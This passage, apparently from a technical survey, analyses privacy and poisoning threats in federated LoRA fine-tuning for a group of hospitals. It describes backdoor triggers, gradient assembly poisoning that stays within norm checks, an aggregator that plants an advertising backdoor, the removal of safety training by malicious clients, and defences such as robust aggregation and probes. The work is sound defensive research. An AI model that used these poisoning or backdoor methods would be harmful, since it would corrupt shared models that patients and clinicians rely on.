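SHE-LoRA's reported savings, up to 99.8% of encryption time and 94.9% of communication, are relative to MaskCrypt, an earlier selective encryption method that Liu and colleagues implemented with Paillier, so they don't show how much time and communication encryption adds. With 10% of OpenLLaMA-3B's LoRA parameters encrypted, SHE-LoRA spent 262 seconds on encryption over five rounds and produced 1,868 MB of ciphertext, compared with 15,375 seconds and 5,323 MB for MaskCrypt. Liu and colleagues also found that the training time per round rose in proportion to the share of parameters they encrypted, mostly because of the server's arithmetic on ciphertexts.

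To measure the remaining leakage, they ran DAGER against rank-256 updates with a single column encrypted. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores out of 100.

| Dataset | Protection | Batch of 4 | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | None | 90.3 | 81.0 | 42.3 |
| SST-2 | SHE-LoRA | 66.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | None | 59.1 | 19.3 | 1.4 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | SHE-LoRA | 24.9 | 0 | 0 |

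At batch size 4, the attack still recovered much of the text. The zeros show that DAGER failed in its published form, but they are weak evidence that the text was safe. DAGER tests whether a word's embedding lies in the span of the gradient, and a single missing coordinate disrupts that test. An attacker who worked out which coordinate was missing could drop it from every embedding and run the test on the other 3,199, because a vector in the span stays in the span when the same coordinate is removed from both. SHE-LoRA moves columns around, which makes the missing coordinate harder to identify, but Liu and colleagues did not test an attack adapted to their defence.

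The evidence on accuracy is also thin. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 28.2% on MMLU after training with SHE-LoRA and 27.4% with the best unencrypted method. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, and both results are so close to this that the comparison could hardly reveal any loss of accuracy.

A trusted third party gives all clients the same decryption key. If one hospital passes it to the vendor, the encryption no longer protects any client's updates. Liu and colleagues suggest fixing this with threshold encryption, which requires several clients to decrypt together, but they did not build it.

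### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. The vendor could run the averaging there, and the hospitals could check this through remote attestation:

1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, such as Intel or AMD.
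3. Each hospital checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it agreed to.
4. If they match, the hospital encrypts its update with a key that only this program holds.

The program decrypts the updates inside the environment and releases only the average. Because it works on decrypted updates, it can also clip them, reject suspicious ones or add the noise for differential privacy. This removes a weakness of server-added noise, which is that the hospitals have to trust the vendor to add it.

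Google researchers proposed such a system for phones in *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024). A phone encrypts its data and attaches a policy that lists which programs may process it. A key management service, which also runs in a trusted environment, releases the decryption key only to those programs. Google publishes the source code so outsiders can check what the approved programs do. In 2025 the company reported using this approach in its keyboard to find common words missing from the dictionary.

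Averaging LoRA updates takes little computation, so an ordinary processor can handle it. Training a large model inside a trusted environment requires a graphics processor with the same protection, which Nvidia introduced with its H100. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that this protection slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and that the slowdown was almost zero for large models and long texts. Nearly all of it came from encrypting data moving between the main processor and the graphics processor. The slowdown may be larger for training across many graphics processors, which exchange far more data than the queries they measured.

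### Physical attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that break these protections with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory. Each attack undermines a different assumption.

*WireTap* (Seto, Duran and colleagues, 2025) shows that an observer can extract information from encrypted memory. Intel's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers watched for repeated ciphertexts and used them to recover the key that Intel's SGX technology uses to sign attestations.

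*Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) breaks the assumption that a memory address keeps pointing to the same place. It uses an interposer, a device placed between the processor and memory, that costs about $50. The interposer behaves normally while the machine starts up and checks its memory. It then redirects protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls, which lets the attacker read or replace their contents. The attack worked against Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

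*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) shows that a valid signature doesn't prove that a program is running on protected hardware. The researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extend the approach to newer DDR5 memory and Intel's TDX, and extracted attestation keys that let an attacker make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. They then used the keys to undermine the attestation of Nvidia's confidential graphics processors, which relies on the main processor being trustworthy.

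All three attacks require physical access to a machine, and Intel and AMD say their products are not designed to protect against such attacks. This is a problem for the hospitals if the server is in the vendor's building, because the vendor is the party they want protection from and would have physical access. A large cloud provider would be a safer host, but the hospitals would also need proof that the attestation came from a machine in that provider's data centre, since an attacker who steals a key from one machine can sign false attestations anywhere.

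### How the three compare

| Method | What the hospitals must trust | Main cost | What the vendor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | That too few hospitals collude with the vendor to unmask an update | About twice the data, and extra messages each round | The combined update |
| Homomorphic encryption with one shared key | That no hospital gives the vendor the key | About 25 times the data with CKKS, and slow arithmetic | Nothing that is encrypted; with SHE-LoRA, most of each update |
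| Trusted execution environment | The chip maker, the program, and whoever can physically reach the machine | Special hardware and a small slowdown | Whatever the program releases |

For five hospitals that use LoRA, secure aggregation is the best starting point, because it adds little overhead and doesn't depend on who owns the server. A trusted environment is more useful when someone has to inspect the updates, since masks and encryption also hide a malicious hospital's update. The hospitals could also combine the two by having a trusted environment add up the masked updates, so that breaking the hardware alone would not expose any hospital's update.

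### What hidden updates still give away

Hiding individual updates protects a hospital only as well as the other updates in the sum conceal its own. Five clients give little protection, because four colluding hospitals can subtract their updates from the sum to recover the fifth, and the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues recovers sentences from summed gradients.

A malicious server can isolate one client's update even when it sees only the sum of all updates. In MineGrad, the server sends its altered LoRA matrices to one victim and matrices full of zeros to everyone else. When both $A$ and $B$ are zero, their gradients are zero too, so the sum contains only the victim's update. Sami and colleagues recovered every token of 16-token texts this way and about 80% of the tokens in 32-token texts. The results were the same with 25 clients as with 100, so a larger federation gave no extra protection.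 The researchers also targeted two clients at once by using different layers of the model for each.

The hospitals can block this version of the attack by comparing checksums of the models they receive before training. They could also build the checksum into the secrets that generate their masks. Masks would then cancel only between hospitals with identical models, and a vendor that sent out different models would receive random numbers. A trusted environment could also ensure that every hospital gets the same model if the approved program distributed it. These measures don't stop the vendor from sending the same harmful model to everyone, although the vendor would then get a mixture of all the hospitals' texts. Clipping still defends against MineGrad, and each hospital can clip its own update before masking or encrypting it.

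All three methods leave the sum unchanged, so the shared model memorises as much as before. Limiting memorisation still requires differential privacy, which needs less noise with secure aggregation because each hospital has to add only its share.

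## Poisoned updates, backdoors and robust aggregation

Masks and encryption stop the vendor from reading a hospital's update, but they don't prevent poisoning, which is the corruption of training data or updates. Poisoning can come from a hospital, the vendor, or an outsider who gets false text into data that honest hospitals later train on.

### Damage, backdoors and unusual data

Untargeted poisoning makes the model worse in general. For example, it might miss drug names in every kind of note. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a trigger, so the model might leave allergies out of its summary whenever a note mentions a certain clinic.

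Researchers judge a backdoor by its success rate and the model's clean accuracy. The success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's output. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. If both are high, hospitals training a shared model could test it on ordinary clinical notes and not detect the backdoor.

An honest client can also send an unusual update, as when a children's clinic trains on its own notes. If the server discards that update, the model performs worse for children. A backdoored update may look more ordinary than the clinic's, because most of it comes from normal training.

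### Combining five values

A robust aggregation rule limits how far one client can pull the result. Suppose four honest hospitals send 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.1 for a single weight, and the fifth sends 50. The rules below count all hospitals equally, which also stops a hospital from gaining influence by overstating its number of notes.

- The mean adds up all five values and divides by five.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other three.
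- The median takes the middle value.
- Krum chooses the value that lies closest to its neighbours. With $n$ clients and $f$ assumed attackers, it gives each value a score, the sum of its squared distances to the nearest $n - f - 2$ others, and picks the lowest. Here that means two neighbours. The value 1.1 scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, 1.0 scores 0.05, and 50 scores more than 4,700.

| Rule | Fifth hospital sends 50 | Fifth hospital sends 1.15 |
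|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.82 | 1.05 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.1 | 1.08 |
| Median | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Krum | 1.1 | 1.15 |

All three robust rules stop the 50. But if the attacker sends 1.15 instead, Krum selects it, because it lies between two honest values. The honest average is 1.025, so the attacker has moved the weight by 0.125, further than the same value would have moved the plain mean. The shift is small, but the attacker can repeat it in every round. Honest hospitals would correct a change that harmed their own results, but not a backdoor, because their notes lack the trigger and they see no sign of it in training.

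An attacker's changes are harder to detect in real updates. The median and trimmed mean treat each weight separately, while Krum compares whole updates and keeps one hospital's update. Suppose two honest updates differ by 0.01 in each of 4 million weights. The distance between them is $0.01 \times \sqrt{4{,}000{,}000} = 20$. An attacker who copies one of them and changes 10,000 weights by 0.1 moves it by only $0.1 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 10$, half the distance between the honest updates.

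### What the rules assume

Robust rules need an honest majority. If three of the five hospitals send 50, the median is 50. Krum's standard guarantee needs at least $2f + 3$ clients to tolerate $f$ attackers, so five hospitals can tolerate one. The trimmed mean can also tolerate one if it drops one value at each end.

The rules also depend on honest updates being similar. If the children's clinic honestly sends 3.0 while the others send values near 1, the median and Krum treat its update as they would an attacker's. Even without an attack, Krum discards four hospitals' updates in every round. A variant called Multi-Krum discards fewer by averaging several of the best-scoring updates.

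### The gap between LoRA's factors and their product

Averaging LoRA's $B$ and $A$ separately introduces cross terms into their product, as described earlier, and many systems also check the two matrices separately. With single numbers in place of matrices, suppose one client sends $(B, A) = (1, 1)$ and another sends $(-1, -1)$. Both products are 1, so the two updates make the same change to the model. But the averaged factors are both 0, so their product is 0 instead of 1. A rule that compared the factors would also treat the two updates as opposites. Clients start each round from the same matrices, so a complete reversal is unlikely in practice, but a mismatch between factors and product can still occur.

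An attacker can use this gap. Suppose three honest clients send (1.2, 0.8), (0.8, 1.2) and (1.0, 1.0), with products of 0.96, 0.96 and 1.00. A malicious client sends (1.2, 1.2). Neither number exceeds the honest maximum of 1.2, so the update passes when each number is checked separately, but its product is 1.44.

*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this weakness, called gradient assembly poisoning. The attacker first trains offline a pair of matrices whose product causes the unwanted behaviour. In each round, it then sends matrices that pull the average towards this pair, while keeping each matrix within the range of honest clients' updates.

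They tested the attack with ten clients, two of them malicious, on a public set of 15,000 instructions. With ChatGLM-6B, BLEU fell from 0.76 to 0.57 and grammar errors per answer rose from 3.9 to 13.3. The share of openly malicious answers rose from 0.3% to 5.6% with ChatGLM-6B and from 1.4% to 6.6% with LLaMA-7B. The paper's headline increase of over 800% in factual errors is a rise from 0.81% to 7.56% on one group of topics. The results for LLaMA-13B are inconsistent. The introduction reports a fall in BLEU from 0.83 to 0.71, but the results table shows a rise from 0.77 to 0.83. The evidence that the attack evades detection is stronger. Three standard detectors, including a limit on the size of each matrix, caught at most 1.2% of the malicious updates.

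Dong and colleagues suggest that the server should check the product as well, though they warn that this costs some of LoRA's efficiency. Checking its size costs little, because the server doesn't have to build the full matrix:

$$\lVert BA \rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\left[(B^{\top}B)(AA^{\top})\right].$$

Both brackets are $r \times r$ matrices, or 16 by 16 at rank 16. But checking products is not enough if the server still averages the factors. A client could send (10, 0.1), whose product is an ordinary 1. Averaging this with an honest client's (1, 1) gives factors of 5.5 and 0.55, whose product is about 3. The server can prevent this by averaging the products instead, as SHE-LoRA does. FFA-LoRA also prevents it by freezing $A$, which leaves only one matrix to check. With either change, a value of 1.15 still gets through, as in the previous example.

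### Whether untargeted attacks are practical

A 2024 survey of the field judged untargeted attacks impractical at this scale. That is plausible for phones, where an attacker would need a very large number of devices to move the average, but less convincing for a small consortium. In an experiment by Dong and colleagues, two clients out of ten were enough to damage ChatGLM-6B.

A cruder attack can ruin a model. In *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), malicious clients normally multiplied their updates by 1.2 to give them more weight. When they multiplied them by 2, the shared model collapsed and produced repeated strings such as "2024 2024". Hospitals would notice this immediately and could return to the previous round's model, so the attack would do little more than delay them. A model that misses a few more drug names than it should is more dangerous, because the hospitals might blame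 the errors on differences in their data.

### Poisoned data at honest hospitals

Honest clients can introduce a backdoor by training on poisoned data. The hospitals might all buy annotated notes from one supplier, or train on text that anyone can edit. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied this case with ten honest clients that fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B on general-knowledge questions for 100 rounds, using LoRA at rank 4. The trigger was either a common word, "Firstly", or one of several meaningless strings.

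With 10% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor's success rate was between 93% and 99.5%, and the common word worked about as well as a trigger as the meaningless strings did. With 2% poisoned and spread evenly over all clients, the success rate was still above 70%. Clean accuracy fell only slightly as the poisoned share increased.

Poisoned data is more effective when it is spread over many clients. When one of the ten clients had poisoned data, at a share of 10%, the attack's success rate was below 1%. With four such clients, it was above 60%. If the 10% refers to each affected client's own data, the overall share with four clients was 4%, and half that share gave a success rate above 70% when it was spread evenly. Averaging cancels some of the differences between clients' ordinary training, but it keeps a change that all of them make.

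Zhao and colleagues also tracked this shared change during training. Its strength rose quickly, then faded because a model that already gives the attacker's answer has nothing more to learn from the poisoned examples. After that, the affected clients' updates look like other clients' updates. A server that starts checking late in training could therefore miss a backdoor already in the model.

Krum and FreqFed, which looks for unusual patterns in the frequencies of an update's values, kept the attack's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half the clients had poisoned data. They reduced clean accuracy by 1 to 2% on average. No tested defence worked well once most clients had poisoned data. The abstract's description of existing defences as "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat is therefore broader than the experiments support.

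### Looking for clients that agree too closely

FedGraph, the defence that Chen and colleagues propose, looks for updates that are too similar instead of too different. Malicious clients that train on the same backdoor tend to send similar updates, while honest clients with different data spread out. The server applies this idea in every round:

1. It compares each pair of updates by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It links two clients if the similarity is above 0.8.
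2. It describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to everyone else in the network.
3. It looks for a cluster that contains more than half the clients, and gives the clients outside it a weight of zero.

In one of the paper's examples, the four malicious clients are all linked to each other. The six honest clients have no links, so each gets the description (0, 0, 0), and they form the majority cluster.

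The main tests used ten clients, four of them malicious, and half of each malicious client's data was poisoned. In one test, the trigger made Llama-2 7B insult the user. The table averages the results over five trigger designs. Its last row comes from the main setup, with four malicious clients, and the other rows come from tests with fewer.

| Malicious clients out of ten | Success with plain averaging | Success with FedGraph | Malicious clients caught | Honest clients wrongly excluded |
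|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.4% | 32% | 12% |
| 2 | 16% | 0% | 85% | 7% |
| 3 | 38% | 7% | 65% | 6% |
| 4 | 68% | 0% | 96% | 2% |

FedGraph didn't bring attack success rates below 10% in every test, although the paper's abstract says it does so consistently. With three attackers and a trigger based on the current year, the success rate was 34% with FedGraph and 31% without it. With four attackers, some triggers that made Llama-2 refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones still worked 15% to 21% of the time with FedGraph.

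A single malicious client is the hardest to detect because there is no other malicious client for it to resemble. If it has no links, it gets the same (0, 0, 0) as an unconnected honest client. Chen and colleagues argue that this matters little because one attacker in ten achieves little on average. However, one trigger had a success rate of 37%, and one hospital among five has twice the weight of one client among ten. FedGraph would therefore be weakest in the case the hospitals are most likely to face.

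FedGraph also compares LoRA's parameters rather than their products, which leaves the gap that gradient assembly poisoning exploits. It is also unclear how well FedGraph preserves the model's usefulness for ordinary tasks, because every method compared, including plain averaging, produced text that barely overlapped with the reference answers.

FedGraph adds a modest amount of computing. With 50 clients, a round took 3.8 seconds with FedGraph and 3.1 seconds with plain averaging, an increase of about 20%. Those clients took only two local training steps. With hundreds of steps, the percentage increase would be smaller because local training would take up much more of each round. Five hospitals would also add less computing than 50 clients, since they have only 10 pairs to compare.

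FreqFed worked for Zhao and colleagues, but in these tests it caught fewer than a quarter of the malicious clients and excluded about half of the honest ones. This is probably because Zhao and colleagues gave all clients similar data, while Chen and colleagues gave them texts of different lengths. If so, FreqFed's good result depended on honest clients having similar data, which real hospitals often don't have.

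In the same comparison, differential privacy with an epsilon of 3 blocked every backdoor, but the model then produced nonsense. Clipping and noise limit useful training from clients as well as backdoors, so a setting strong enough to stop the attack can also stop the model from learning.

### Comparing groups of clients

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, compare each client with a group instead of one other client at a time. They use a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join several members. The server first multiplies each client's LoRA matrices together to get the change that client's update would make to the model. It then groups each client with those whose updates are most similar.

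A small neural network passes information from clients to their groups and back, and tries to reconstruct who belongs to which group. A client gets a high inconsistency score $\zeta_k$ if its links are hard to reconstruct or if its position has shifted since the last round. If $p_k$ is the client's normal share of the average, its new share is

$$\tilde{p}_k = \frac{p_k\, e^{-\zeta_k/\tau}}{\sum_i p_i\, e^{-\zeta_i/\tau}},$$

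where $\tau$ sets how sharply the score reduces a client's influence.

The researchers tested the hypergraph defence with five honest and two malicious clients, on Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 models with about 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters. The models sorted news items and online questions by topic. The defence was more accurate than the best of three older defences in every test, but only by 0.7 to 1.2 points. On news items with Llama-3.2, it reached 91.4%, against 90.2% for FLTrust, which compares each update with one that the server computes on its own clean data.

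The defences differed more clearly in the weights they gave to clients. The hypergraph defence reduced both attackers' weights to about zero and kept all five honest clients. Multi-Krum sometimes gave the attackers the same weight as honest clients. FoolsGold, which also penalises clients that resemble each other, excluded one honest client for most of training.

Li and colleagues give no results for a model without an attack, or for an attacked model without a defence, so it is unclear how much harm the attackers could have done. They measured general accuracy, not the success of a backdoor. They claim a low overhead but give only a formula for how the work grows, not measured times. The server has to train the small network in every round, but this is unlikely to be a serious burden for five hospitals and one network.

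Attackers who know which defence a server uses can design their updates to evade it, so results against standard attacks probably overstate the protection the defence provides.

### When the vendor plants the backdoor

Robust aggregation can't protect the hospitals from the vendor, which can change the model after combining the updates. The vendor has to avoid making ordinary answers worse when it does this, and Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) show in *When the Aggregator Cheats* that the hospitals' own updates can help. Their example is a medical question-answering model that recommends a particular clinic when a user adds "Can you suggest a clinic?" to a question.

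They first tried other sources of training text on Llama-3.1-8B. Questions and answers generated by a language model gave a 93% success rate, but the quality of ordinary answers, which another language model scored out of 10, fell from 7.7 to 4.7. A public medical dataset gave a success rate of only 32%. The clients' own data gave 95% and kept the quality at 7.5, but the server has no access to that data under an honest protocol.

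The server therefore generates text that resembles the original sentences, which is enough for the attack. It extracts likely words from the clients' updates with a test similar to DAGER's, and prompts an outside language model to write medical questions and answers that contain them. The server then adds the trigger and the advertisement to some of these examples and fine-tunes the final model on the mixture just before release.

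When four clients trained all the model's weights, the best version of the attack succeeded 95% to 100% of the time on four datasets. On one medical dataset, the attacked model's ordinary answers scored 7.4, compared with 7.7 for the clean model's. On the other three, they scored slightly higher than the clean model's, perhaps because the outside language model wrote better text than the original data contained. When the attacker read 5% of the updates, the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time on the two datasets tested. In those tests, 80% of the examples in the final fine-tuning contained the trigger.

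With LoRA at rank 1,024, success rates were 88% to 100%. At rank 512, they fell to 72% and 75% on Llama-3.1-8B. The main experiments don't cover the low ranks that most projects use, because Zhu and colleagues had trouble training their models at ranks of 256 or below. A low rank would limit what the vendor could learn from an update, but not how the vendor could alter the finished model.

Secure aggregation didn't stop the attack, since the sum of the updates still revealed enough about the subject matter. The hospitals need a way to check that the model they receive was averaged as agreed. A trusted execution environment can prove this if it runs the averaging and signs the result. With the simple masking scheme, the hospitals could also send each other their masked updates and add them up themselves, because the masks cancel when all five updates are added.

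### Backdoors in the pretrained model

The vendor's model may contain a backdoor before federated training begins. Robust aggregation won't detect it, because it operates on the updates clients send and the backdoor is in the weights they started from. LoRA leaves those weights frozen. The adapter might happen to change the backdoored behaviour, but ordinary training isn't designed to do this, and the hospitals' notes don't contain the trigger. Safety training may not remove a backdoor either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors that persisted through it.

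Planting a backdoor during pretraining may require little text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on pooled data. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made every model produce gibberish after a trigger, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers saw a similar pattern in fine-tuning.

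For the hospitals, 250 notes would be 5% of the smallest hospital's data and 0.25% of the total. If the number of poisoned notes matters more than their share, adding honest hospitals would dilute the attack less than expected. The result applies most directly to FedSGD, which is equivalent to pooled training. Under FedAvg, Zhao and colleagues found a backdoor success rate below 1% with one affected client, which suggests that averaging weakens a backdoor from a single source. Nobody has shown that 250 poisoned notes at one hospital would be enough under FedAvg.

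The hospitals can reduce the risk by removing copied outside text from their training data, and by testing the finished model on notes with small additions, such as clinic names, dates and template phrases. These tests can find a backdoor only if they happen to include its trigger.

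## Removing a model's safety training through federated fine-tuning

A malicious client can also make the shared model harmful without planting a trigger. The vendor's model has probably had safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. If one hospital fine-tunes its copy on examples of a model complying with such requests, averaging passes part of that change on to the other hospitals. The shared model may then help anyone who asks it for something dangerous, including users unaware of the attack.

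*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this safety alignment drift. The drift affects a broad range of inputs, while a backdoor appears only with its trigger. The paper's definition also covers a model that starts refusing harmless requests. If the model stops refusing harmful requests, the hospitals can detect this more easily than a backdoor by giving it a standard list of such requests after each round. Tests of the model's ordinary work are unlikely to reveal the problem, because it can still read clinical notes as well as before.

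### Losing refusals without an attacker

A loss of safety doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on school maths problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful data did. The choice of harmless examples also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites He and colleagues (2024), who found that harmless examples weakened a model's safety when they resembled harmful ones inside the model.

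Honest clients may also hold harmful text without knowing it. *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with ten clients and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Over 100 rounds, the share of direct harmful requests that succeeded rose from 10.8% to 30.8%. However, about 40% of the training prompts were harmful, which is a high share for accidental contamination.

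The proposed remedy is a small classifier that runs on each client's device and flags harmful requests before training. The client then trains the model to prefer a refusal over the harmful answer. This reduced the attack's success rate to 14.0%, compared with 25.6% when clients deleted the flagged examples. The filtered model scored 38.9% on a test of truthfulness, compared with 45.8% for a model trained only on clean data, so the filter did not undo all the damage. It also works only on clients that choose to run it, so it would not stop a malicious client.

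If the shared model starts complying with harmful requests, the hospitals training it should check their own data before accusing anyone. A toxicology department's notes, for example, might discuss overdoses for good reasons.

### The first demonstration and a repair

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) were the first to demonstrate a deliberate attack, in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*. Three of their ten clients trained on harmful examples, and the other seven trained on real chatbot conversations. Each client had 500 examples, and the server picked three clients at random in each of 100 rounds.

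To measure safety, they gave the finished model harmful requests and had another language model, MD-Judge, classify the answers. The safety score is the percentage it judged safe. When the honest clients' data came from LMSYS-Chat, the attack lowered the score from 66.2 to 26.0 with one set of harmful examples and to 11.4 with another. Helpfulness, scored out of 10 on the first turn of the MT-Bench benchmark, was 4.19 without the attack and 4.14 and 4.19 with it, so a check of ordinary answers would not have revealed the attack.

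The experiment started from a version of Llama 2 without safety training, so the model had to learn to refuse from the honest clients' data. The attackers therefore stopped it from learning to refuse rather than removing existing safety training. The results with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct are closer to the hospitals' case in this respect, although Zhu and colleagues simulated accidental harm.

Ye and colleagues propose a repair that doesn't require the server to identify the attackers. After the last round, the server fine-tunes the averaged LoRA adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 new examples. Some pair a harmful request with a safe answer, and others pair an ordinary request with a helpful answer to keep the model useful. The examples can come from an existing dataset, another language model, or the attacked model, prompted with a reminder that the request is dangerous and needs a safe answer.

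The table shows the results with LMSYS-Chat and the first set of harmful examples.

| Model | Safety score | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.2 | 4.19 |
| Attacked | 26.0 | 4.14 |
| Repaired with an existing dataset | 44.2 | 4.11 |
| Repaired with another model's examples | 84.2 | 4.23 |
| Repaired with its own examples | 72.9 | 3.73 |

Repair with examples from another model worked best for safety in all four combinations of honest and harmful data, and changes in helpfulness ranged from −0.27 to +0.09 points. Repair with the model's own examples lowered helpfulness in all four combinations, by up to 0.41 points. The repair also raised the safety score of a model that had not been attacked from 43.3 to 74.6, but lowered its helpfulness from 4.75 to 4.24.

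Ye and colleagues did not measure how often the repaired model refuses harmless questions. Such refusals matter in a hospital, where a clinician may need to ask about lethal doses. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) shows that malicious clients can make a federated model refuse a chosen topic while its overall safety score stays high, so testing only harmful questions would miss the attack. The hospitals should therefore test whether the model answers legitimate sensitive questions as well as whether it refuses harmful ones.

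A related approach applies Constitutional AI, a method in which a model revises its own answers according to written principles. Noh and Baek (2025), in *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI*, report that a variant kept the safety benefit with 96% less computation.

### How well robust aggregation works

The attack is hard to detect from the clients' updates because honest fine-tuning also teaches a model to follow requests and answer them in detail. When Ye and colleagues compared the directions of the updates, the malicious ones did not form a separate group. None of the six robust aggregation rules they tested came close to restoring safety. The paper's abstract gives the best improvement as 4 points, but in the main results Krum raised one safety score by 5.4 points, from 11.4 to 16.7, and another rule gained 15 points on a cruder test that searches answers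 for refusal phrases.

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on newer models with a similar federation. With Llama3.1-8B and LMSYS-Chat, the safety score was 75.77 without malicious clients, 20.77 when they made up 20% of the federation, 14.81 at 30%, 7.31 at 40% and 7.69 at 50%. Most of the damage therefore came from the first two malicious clients.

The next table compares ways of combining updates when 30% of clients are malicious, again with LMSYS-Chat. It includes four of the seven robust rules that Tao and colleagues tested. DnC removes outliers along the direction in which the updates vary most. The last three rows use the paper's own defence, a trained classifier called a probe.

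| Method | Llama3.1-8B safety | Llama3.1-8B helpfulness | Qwen2.5-7B safety | Qwen2.5-7B helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 75.77 | 2.72 | 96.15 | 5.14 |
| Plain averaging | 14.81 | 3.18 | 44.23 | 5.15 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.35 | 3.16 | 43.46 | 4.75 |
| Multi-Krum | 20.58 | 2.96 | 59.04 | 5.16 |
| FoolsGold | 18.08 | 3.15 | 60.96 | 5.16 |
| DnC | 16.92 | 2.95 | 67.12 | 4.58 |
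| Probe on every local step | 76.35 | 3.07 | 58.46 | 5.04 |
| Probe on the final update | 65.96 | 3.05 | 56.73 | 5.14 |
| Probe on a shadow adapter | 77.12 | 3.20 | 96.92 | 5.17 |

The paper's conclusion that traditional defences "fail" is too broad. None of the robust aggregation rules helped much on Llama, but several recovered part of the lost safety on Qwen, and in one of the four Qwen settings DnC did better than two of the three probes. Those two probes did much better in the other three settings, and the third, the shadow version, scored about 96 or more in all four.

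The setup was also unfavourable to the robust rules. The server combined only three updates per round, but Krum needs at least five to tolerate one attacker. With three malicious clients out of ten, at least two of the three chosen clients are malicious in about 18% of rounds, and no rule that relies on an honest majority can work in those rounds. Krum might do better with five hospitals all taking part in every round, though it would still have to distinguish malicious updates from similar honest ones.

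### A classifier trained to recognise harmful updates

The probe works from examples instead of comparing clients with each other. Before the federation starts, Tao and colleagues simulate honest and malicious clients and record how LoRA's $B$ matrices in the model's first layer change during local training. They join these changes into one long vector, scale it to length 1 to get $\tilde{x}$, and fit a linear classifier:

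$$s = \sigma(a^{\top}\tilde{x} + c).$$

Training sets the weights $a$ and the constant $c$, and the function $\sigma$ turns the result into a score $s$ between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the update is malicious. In the versions that check individual steps, a score of 0.8 or more counts as malicious.

The probe can detect malicious clients that comparing updates would miss. Suppose an honest client's update is (10, 1) and a malicious client's is (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so they look almost the same, but a classifier that has learned to ignore the first number and check the sign of the second can separate them perfectly.

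Tao and colleagues use the score to reduce a suspicious client's weight in the average. One version checks every local training step, and another checks only the final update. In the third, each client also trains a second LoRA adapter, the shadow adapter, which never becomes part of the shared model. If the probe flags a fraction $\rho$ of the shadow adapter's steps, the client's weight is multiplied by $(1-\rho)^7$. One flagged step in ten reduces the weight to 48% of its original value, and five in ten reduce it to less than 1%.

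On Llama, the shadow version caught at least 99% of malicious samples and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest ones. It kept the LMSYS-Chat safety score between 75.0 and 77.3 as the malicious share rose from 20% to 50%. It protected the model less completely on WildChat, another set of chatbot conversations. In one test where half the clients were malicious, the score was 36.7, compared with 52.7 without an attack and 4.4 with plain averaging.

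The paper states three limits:

- All clients must start LoRA from the same random values as the simulation did. The gradient for $B$ is the gradient for the full weight matrix multiplied by $A^{\top}$, so a different $A$ produces a different change in $B$ from the same text. The hospitals could meet this condition easily, because the vendor sends out the starting matrices.
- A probe may not work on another model, or even on another version of the same model, so each one may need a new probe.
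- Updates change in character as the shared model learns, which makes the probe less reliable. Tao and colleagues therefore freeze the clients' ratings after 20 of the 100 rounds in the first two versions. A client that turned malicious in round 21 would keep its good rating.

The shadow adapter largely avoids this drift. It doubled GPU memory use from 20.6 to 41.2 GB but increased training time by only about 3%.

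The detection rates may also be too optimistic for the hospitals, because the probe was trained on both kinds of data, using different examples from the same datasets that the simulated clients later used. A vendor would need examples of honest updates from clinical notes, including unusual ones such as those from a children's clinic, or the probe might mistake an unfamiliar specialism for an attack.

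### Filtering during training or repair afterwards

Filtering with a shadow adapter requires trust in the clients it is supposed to check. Each client runs its own shadow adapter, so a malicious hospital could train the shadow adapter on harmless notes and the real adapter on harmful examples. The hospitals could prevent this by running local training in trusted execution environments, but every site would need suitable hardware. The probe also requires access to each client's individual update, which secure aggregation prevents.

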